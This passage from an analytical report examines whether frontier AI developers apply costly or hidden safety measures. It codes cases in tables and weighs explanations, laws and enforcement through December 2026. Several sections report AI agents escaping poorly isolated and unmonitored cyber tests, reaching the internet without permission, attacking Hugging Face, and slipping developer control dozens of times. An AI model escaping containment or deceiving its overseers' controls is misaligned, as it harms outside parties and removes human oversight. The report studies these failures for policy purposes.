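| Outside testing before release | Costly, hidden | 4 |
| Trials of whether the model helps people do harm | Costly, hidden | 0 |
| Independent review of the company's own safety tests | Probably cheap, hidden | 0 |

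This fits the claim better than the White House study does, although the last four rows have the same disclosure problem. The zero for trials with human participants is stronger evidence than usual in Anthropic's case, because the Future of Life Institute found that the company listed the kinds of test it had run on Claude Opus 4.7 and the list included no such trial. Anthropic had run two for the previous model, Opus 4.6, so it knew how to run them. It may have considered the earlier results sufficient for a similar model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had also been used in a laboratory trial, but the institute found no new one for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

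The count of rewards programmes includes doubtful cases. Anthropic's programme is private, though the company has disclosed that it exists. xAI's programme pays for ordinary security flaws and explicitly excludes the model's behaviour. The Future of Life Institute praises Meta in its summary because Meta's rewards "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the evidence sheet given to the graders describes a programme restricted to privacy and security problems. If the sheet is correct, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly paid for reports of flaws in a model's behaviour, the kind that matters most here.

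The institute left weight security out of the Index because companies rarely disclose it. This is more cautious than scoring non-disclosure as zero, but it means the Index can't show whether companies neglect one of the most important hidden measures.

A survey can partly solve this problem. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests of its GLM-5 model before release, which nobody could have established from the company's silence. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use had begun. But companies can decline to answer, as xAI did for the first time in 2026.

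### The cases, coded

The table below applies the two scales to the cases from earlier sections. It adds three findings from the Index: Z.ai and Mistral had published no safety framework, although both had promised one at the Seoul summit, and Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5. The table leaves out disputes in which nobody has established that the developer was obliged to take the measure or failed to take it.

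"Applied" means the developer used the measure, though in some cases only the developer's own account supports this. "Delayed" describes system cards that the developer published after releasing the model, but without missing a known deadline. If a developer later improved a measure, the table shows only the first result.

| Measure and main cost | Applied | Fell short | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
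| **Cheap, visible** | | | |
| System cards (staff time) | o3 and o4-mini (one card), Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra | Delayed: Deep Research, Grok 4, Grok 4.20, Grok 4.5. Partial: Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unused: GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon |
| Safety frameworks (staff time) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Late: xAI. Unused: Z.ai, Mistral | |
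| Rewards for reporting jailbreaks, 2024 (money) | | Partial: Google, Microsoft, Meta | |
| Embedded evaluators (staff time) | Anthropic | Partial: OpenAI | |
| Defining ASL-4 tests early (staff time) | | Withdrawn: Anthropic | |
| **Cheap, hidden** | | | |
| Filtering hazardous training data (money) | gpt-oss | | Google, Meta, Anthropic |
| Self-replication tests, 2024 (staff time) | | Partial: Meta | Microsoft |
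| Basic danger tests of open-weight models (staff time) | | Partial: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Board review of GPT-4 before use in India (launch time) | | Late: Microsoft | |
| Outside retest of GPT-5.5's safeguards (launch time) | | Partial: OpenAI | |
| Screening answers as well as requests, Grok 4.20 (computing power) | | Partial: xAI | |
| Isolating cyber tests, 2026 (staff time) | | Partial: OpenAI, Anthropic | |
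| Monitoring cyber tests, July 2026 (computing power) | | Partial: OpenAI | |
| **Costly, visible** | | | |
| Text watermarks (users) | Anthropic | Partial: Google. Unused until autumn 2026: OpenAI | |
| Limits on sexual images of real people (users) | OpenAI | Partial: xAI | |
| Withholding or restricting a model (sales) | Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra | | |
| Unconditional pause pledge (launch time) | | Withdrawn: Anthropic | |
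| **Costly, hidden** | | | |
| Weight security (staff productivity) | Anthropic, against outsiders | Withdrawn: Anthropic, against sophisticated insiders | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Outside tests before release (launch time) | | Partial: Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unused: xAI, Z.ai | OpenAI, until mid-2024 |
| Danger tests on fine-tuned models (launch time) | gpt-oss | Partial: OpenAI's models of early 2025 | |
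| Misuse classifiers, 2025 (computing power) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | | |
| A fifth of computing power for safety (computing power) | | Partial: OpenAI | |
| Training pauses after incidents, 2026 (research time) | OpenAI, Anthropic | | |

That makes 66 cases. The percentages below leave out the undisclosed ones.

| Type of measure | Applied | Fell short | Undisclosed | Share applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
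| Cheap, visible | 11 | 14 | 2 | 44% |
| Cheap, hidden | 1 | 8 | 5 | 11% |
| Costly, visible | 5 | 4 | 0 | 56% |
| Costly, hidden | 7 | 6 | 3 | 54% |

Developers applied the costly, hidden measures slightly more often than the cheap, visible ones, the opposite of the claim's prediction.

Two debatable decisions affect this result. The first is to count the four delayed system cards as failures, although nobody has shown that they missed a deadline. If they count as applied, the share for cheap, visible measures rises to 60%. The second is to treat classifiers as hidden. Users can see a refusal, but they usually can't tell whether a classifier or the model's training caused it. A skilled tester sometimes can, so another coder might call classifiers visible.

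With both changes, developers applied 62% of the visible measures and 26% of the hidden ones. They applied cheap and costly measures at similar rates, 47% and 55%. Visibility may matter, depending on how one codes a few cases. Under either coding, the table does not support the idea that developers choose the cheaper measures.

### Three measures that don't fit

System cards are the clearest counterexample to the claim. They are about as cheap and visible as a safety measure can be, yet only half of the 12 cards that can be judged were published complete and on time. Differences within one company are especially hard to explain by cost. xAI published the card for Grok 4.1 on release day but took seven weeks to publish the one for Grok 4.20, which can't have cost much more to write.

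One possible answer is that the scale leaves out the cost of what a card reveals. A company could lose customers by publishing an embarrassing test result, even if writing it up takes only an afternoon. That would also help explain why all 16 White House signatories described their models' abilities but so few reported safety evaluations. It doesn't fit Grok 4.20 well, though, since xAI eventually published the unflattering results. And if every unwelcome disclosure counts as costly, the claim becomes very hard to disprove.

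The evidence is too thin to say that data filtering is a cheap measure developers neglect, though it looks like one. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, but in the other three cases the developers have not disclosed whether they did. Because filtering is hidden from outsiders, we would expect little documentation of it whether or not companies use it.

Filtering may also cost more than the computing bill, because the finished model may do worse in related areas of biology. A developer that sells to drug companies could reasonably count that as a loss of product quality, which would move filtering into the costly group.

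Classifiers are the opposite kind of exception. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their screening in 2025, when the best published system still added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run a model. That is hard to explain if companies neglect every measure that is costly and hidden.

However, the cost may have been lower than the percentage suggests. The hypothetical developer used earlier would pay $474 million a year to screen all its traffic this way. If it screened only its most capable model, and that model accounted for a tenth of the computing power spent on customers, it would pay about $47 million. That is just under 1% of its $5 billion computing budget, so the measure would count as cheap. The companies haven't published enough figures to show whether their classifiers were cheap by this standard. Even if all three were, developers would still have applied 41% of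 the cheap measures and 47% of the costly ones, which wouldn't strengthen the claim about cost.

### What a hand-picked sample can't show

The percentages describe these 66 cases and are not rates for the industry. The table includes only cases that somebody wrote about, and people write about some kinds of measure far more than others.

This probably explains the very low figure for cheap, hidden measures. Newspapers report on a cyber test when its isolation fails and a model breaks into another company, but not when the isolation works. There could be hundreds of well-isolated tests for each failure, and the table would look the same. The figure for costly, hidden measures is biased in the opposite direction, because a company that gives up two weeks of training has good reason to announce it.

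The choice of cases can also change the result directly. The Index records outside testing of leading models at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in 2026. Adding those four cases as "applied" would raise the share for costly, hidden measures from 54% to 65%. A search for more failures could lower the share just as easily.

The cases also aren't independent. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 35 of the 66, partly because they disclose more than their competitors and partly because journalists follow them closely. OpenAI's isolation and monitoring failures in July 2026 count as two cases but were part of one incident. A company that published nothing would hardly appear in the table, which could make it look better than one that admitted its mistakes.

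Hindsight can also bias the ratings. Anyone who knows that a developer skipped a measure may be tempted to rate its cost higher, or lower if they want the company to look bad. Wang and colleagues had two scorers and a written standard for every indicator, and the scorers still disagreed on almost a quarter of their decisions.

A better test would start with a fixed list of measures and cover every major release over a set period, including the uneventful ones. One group would rate the cost of each measure without knowing what the developers did, and another would find out what they did. SemiAnalysis came closest to this coverage with its count of 857 Chinese models, but it examined only published safety tests, which are visible. To study hidden measures, researchers would need access to company records, or at least a survey that every company had to answer.

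## Why measures were left out and what brought them in

The coded cases offer little evidence that developers skip the most expensive measures. At least six other explanations are possible: the developer may have judged the risk low, doubted that the measure worked, lacked a mature technique, used the measure in secret, feared losing to rivals, or made an organisational mistake. Each explanation would show up differently in the documents and dates, though more than one can apply to the same case.

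### Explanations other than cost

A developer that skipped a safeguard because it saw little danger should have recorded that judgment before the release, with test results to support it. It should also have added the safeguard once later tests came out worse. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so in 2025, releasing new models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

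The explanation is weaker for GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI relied on proxy tests and a disputed interpretation of its framework to judge that the model didn't need the misalignment safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguards for large-scale internal use.

It is even harder to apply to the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI ran those tests to find out how dangerous its models were, so it can't have assumed they were harmless, though it may have thought an escape unlikely. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The warnings OpenAI received in May and June support his claim.

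A developer that left out a measure because it doubted the measure worked should be able to point to a failed experiment or to an alternative it used for the same purpose. Anthropic, for example, tested a two-stage data filter that slightly increased hazardous knowledge. That result would have been a fair reason to stop, but Anthropic went on to find a simpler filter that worked. Doubt does much less to explain why OpenAI left out its text watermark, which the company's own documents reportedly described as highly effective.

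A missing technique is a good explanation for leaving out a measure if nobody had used the measure at a similar scale and several companies adopted it soon after somebody did. No company can be blamed for lacking SL5 chips in 2026, since manufacturers had not built them. Developers of open-weight models had the same excuse for skipping worst-case tests until August 2025. The excuse does not apply to the monitor missing from OpenAI's cyber tests, since OpenAI was already using that monitor on most of its internal coding.

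*The developer may have used the measure without disclosing it.* Google's outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro may be such a case, because Google named the UK's AISI as a tester in August 2025 after leaving the question of who tested the model unanswered in April. If this were common, officials with access to confidential records should find that companies do more than they disclose publicly.

The first such findings count against the secrecy explanation. WGCU's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not confirmed cyberattacks. Without the number of test runs, we can't tell whether 80 is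 a high rate. In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents, and the office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The documents may only have lacked detail, but the episode does not support the secrecy explanation.

Fear of rivals is partly a cost explanation, since losing customers means losing revenue, but a developer with this fear would accept the burden if its competitors had to bear it too. We would therefore expect developers to make promises with exceptions in case rivals are careless, as in Anthropic's revised pause pledge, and to ask for rules that bind everyone, as in OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53. Fear of rivals doesn't explain why developers left out measures that take little effort and that customers never see, such as checking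 a network setting before a test, because these wouldn't make a developer lose its lead.

An organisational mistake is likely when the company already uses the measure elsewhere, extending it would take few resources, and a warning doesn't reach anyone who acts on it. OpenAI's July failure fits this description very well. WGCU reports that the company later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. xAI's seven-week delay in publishing the Grok 4.20 card could also be a mistake, since it had published the previous card on release day, but it gave no explanation.

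Bonta rejects this account of OpenAI and blames a culture that puts growth and fast development above safety. His office also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his further allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls. OpenAI answers that every major laboratory has identified the same problem. That is a fair objection to being singled out, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wasn't moving too fast, since the whole industry could be.

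A company's response to warnings is better evidence of why it left a measure out. One badly configured test is a mistake, but OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July after several warnings, which looks more like a choice about priorities. More than one explanation can also apply, since a company that fears its rivals gives its staff less time to notice mistakes.

### What came before late adoption

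A developer that adopts a safety measure after a law or a scandal might have adopted it anyway. The evidence that the law or scandal caused the change is stronger if the measure closely matches what the law required or the scandal exposed, if the developer had shown no plan to adopt it, and if nothing changed where there was no such law or scandal.

By these standards, the best-supported cause is a law. OpenAI left its text watermark unused for at least two years, then announced a rollout limited to the EU two months after the EU's marking duty began to apply. Because OpenAI left the same product unmarked where the duty didn't apply, this is about as close to a controlled experiment as this subject offers. Anthropic announced in the month the duty took effect that it would mark text from new models, but this is weaker evidence because the policy applies worldwide.

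The strongest evidence that an incident brought in safety measures is the changes OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack. It required stronger virtual machines from 20 July, the day it linked the attack to its own agents, and it removed the service through which they had escaped. These changes closely match the failure. The first began a day before OpenAI revealed its role, so press criticism of the company can't have caused it, although OpenAI must have expected criticism. OpenAI also presents the changes as a response to the incident. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company's steps since then include stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

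The monitoring rule of 18 August has a second possible cause. OpenAI was then preparing GPT-6 Astra, which it soon rated Critical for cyber attacks, and its framework required strong safeguards at that level. The incident probably made the rule come sooner and apply more widely, but OpenAI would have needed something similar for Astra even without it.

An incident doesn't always lead a developer to adopt a safety measure. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission in May, and the company kept running tests of this kind. Unlike the May incident, the July attack had a victim outside the company, who noticed and announced it.

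Developers have also adopted measures because a model crossed a threshold in their own frameworks, usually on time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High for cyber risk, it withheld full access through the programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. It also reserved the riskiest uses for vetted security professionals, according to Fortune (2026). These limits began with the model that crossed the threshold and addressed the risk the threshold covered. The framework seems to have determined which measures the model got, but OpenAI relied on its own interpretation of the framework to rule out the misalignment safeguards.

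The clearest case of outside pressure working is Grok's image tool. xAI announced a restriction on 14 January, within days of worldwide criticism. It had marketed permissive image-making, so it is unlikely to have been planning the change. Several governments were threatening to suspend the service, so it is hard to tell which critics mattered. Attorney General Bonta also opened an investigation that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). There is less evidence that bad press works on its own. Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card two weeks after Fortune asked about it, but had told the magazine that a report was already on its way.

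Falling cost is the least convincing explanation for why developers adopted these measures. Anthropic found its prototype classifiers too expensive to be practical, and it deployed a cheaper version in a product within months of announcing it. The lower cost made this possible, but the timing depended on the ASL-3 threshold, since the deployment was for Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic placed under ASL-3. The much larger fall in cost came after that deployment, and xAI was still slow to follow. Text watermarks had been cheap to run since 2023, but OpenAI waited for a law before adopting them.

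### What the laws had done by December 2026

| Law | When it applied | Official action known by early December | Known fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | None under SB 53 itself | None |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Information requests to more than 30 companies, then further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | None |
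| California's laws on AI auditors (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Signed in September 2026; registration of auditors due by 2029 | An order to speed up some deadlines | None |

SB 53 has made little visible difference to whether companies publish safety frameworks, because most of the leading ones already did. The law's findings, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and cases, describe frameworks as an existing voluntary best practice but add that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Reporting is therefore the fairer test of the law, and the late model cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 suggest a modest effect at most.

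Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). The state had not yet released its official system for reporting incidents, so developers had to use the contact details on a website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. Much of the later evidence will not be public, because the incident reports are confidential and the state publishes only anonymized yearly summaries.

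The law is also narrow. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the law's approach "very light-touch" compared with SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Kumayama and colleagues explain that under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack is not known to have hurt anyone, so OpenAI may have had to report it only if the models had used deception against OpenAI's controls in a way that increased catastrophic risk. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan reported that the group's Tyler Johnston called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

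California's first big case against a frontier developer over such failures relies on laws older than SB 53. The state is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It may be able to use SB 53 indirectly, because the unfair competition claim covers unlawful business practices. Under that claim, the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. No court has ruled on the claims.

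The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported them on the 26th. Some of the requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Such requests are a preliminary step and may not lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

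Another set of requests is better evidence of the effect of an unenforced law. Mondaq reports that these requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks, although the duty to publish had begun a year earlier. Some of these companies may have had more time, because the Act set a later deadline for older models. But a summary costs little to produce and its absence is easy to notice, so expense is not an obvious reason for failing to publish one.

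The larger developers were more forthcoming about incidents. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on 31 July, two days before their enforcement powers began, that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the hacking incidents before the public knew. The companies already had a duty to report serious incidents, and the approach of enforcement may have encouraged them to comply. But they might have told the Commission anyway, since the news was about to come out.

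It is unclear whether European law could have required the protections that were missing in July. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the EU can require a watermark on a finished product but not a closed sandbox during development.

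By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An open letter described in the same newsletter urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market, which suggests the EU had not yet used those powers. The letter also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Checking those declarations takes people, but only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when Agence Europe reported on its capacity in 2026.

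There is little systematic research on whether companies comply. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined documentation on Hugging Face, where thousands of mostly smaller developers share models and data. Of the 1,394 English-language documentation cards that named the AI Act, 1,128 (81%) mostly offered short statements about who was responsible for compliance, without explaining how anyone achieved it. The study did not check whether the statements were true, and a developer can comply without naming the Act. Its findings can't be applied to OpenAI or Google, but they are a reason not to count documents as safeguards.

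California's laws on auditors could not have changed much by December. They regulate who may carry out certain audits and give developers an incentive to get one, because an audit can reduce their legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. They don't require developers to get an audit. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year, and raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier companies. A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to embed outside evaluators. Their promise may have influenced the government, as voluntary frameworks had earlier influenced SB 53.

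### Voluntary adoption or compulsion

One interpretation of these events is that developers will voluntarily adopt safety measures as the techniques get cheaper. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, comes close to this view when he defends voluntary testing, though he has not ruled out a law. The classifiers are good evidence for this view, because no law required Anthropic to build them and a year of engineering removed most of their running cost.

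A mandate can also come too early. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act before there is enough evidence may entrench measures that don't work well. If a law had prescribed the best published classifier in February 2025, it would have imposed a computing overhead of nearly 25% on every developer, and might have discouraged the research that reduced the overhead to 1%. A law that required a level of protection but left the method open would have avoided much of this problem.

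On the other reading, developers adopt costly measures only after a mandate or an accident. The open letter to the EU's leaders, whose signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, takes roughly this position when it calls for full enforcement. Sella Nevo points out that a company falls behind if it alone pays for strong weight security, which supports this reading. The best example is OpenAI's costly monitoring of its agents, which the company extended to all tests with tools only after its agents had attacked another business.

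Neither explanation fits every case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google strengthened their classifiers when the best published system was still expensive, though no accident or specific mandate forced them to. Yet developers delayed cheap measures, such as text watermarks and properly closed test environments, until there was a law or an attack. Compulsion appears to matter most when a measure offers the developer no commercial benefit, whatever its cost. Classifiers protect a company from scandal over its own product, while watermarks mostly help teachers and readers, who don't pay for the text.

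The main objection to mandates is that they favour large companies. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he found it too burdensome for developers, and critics of OpenAI's proposals for SB 53 fear that new rules would protect established firms from smaller ones. The objection is much stronger for measures that need dedicated staff than for classifiers and monitoring, whose computing costs rise and fall with use of the model and so are lower for a small company. RAND's smallest recommended security team for SL3, two dozen people, would be 24% of the staff at a company of 100, compared with 5% at a large one.

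Lawmakers can reduce this disadvantage by exempting small companies, as California's SB 53 does from its heavier duties. But a dangerous model stolen from a company of 100 people can do as much harm as one stolen from OpenAI, so exempting small companies from weight security rules would leave out some of the companies that need them most.
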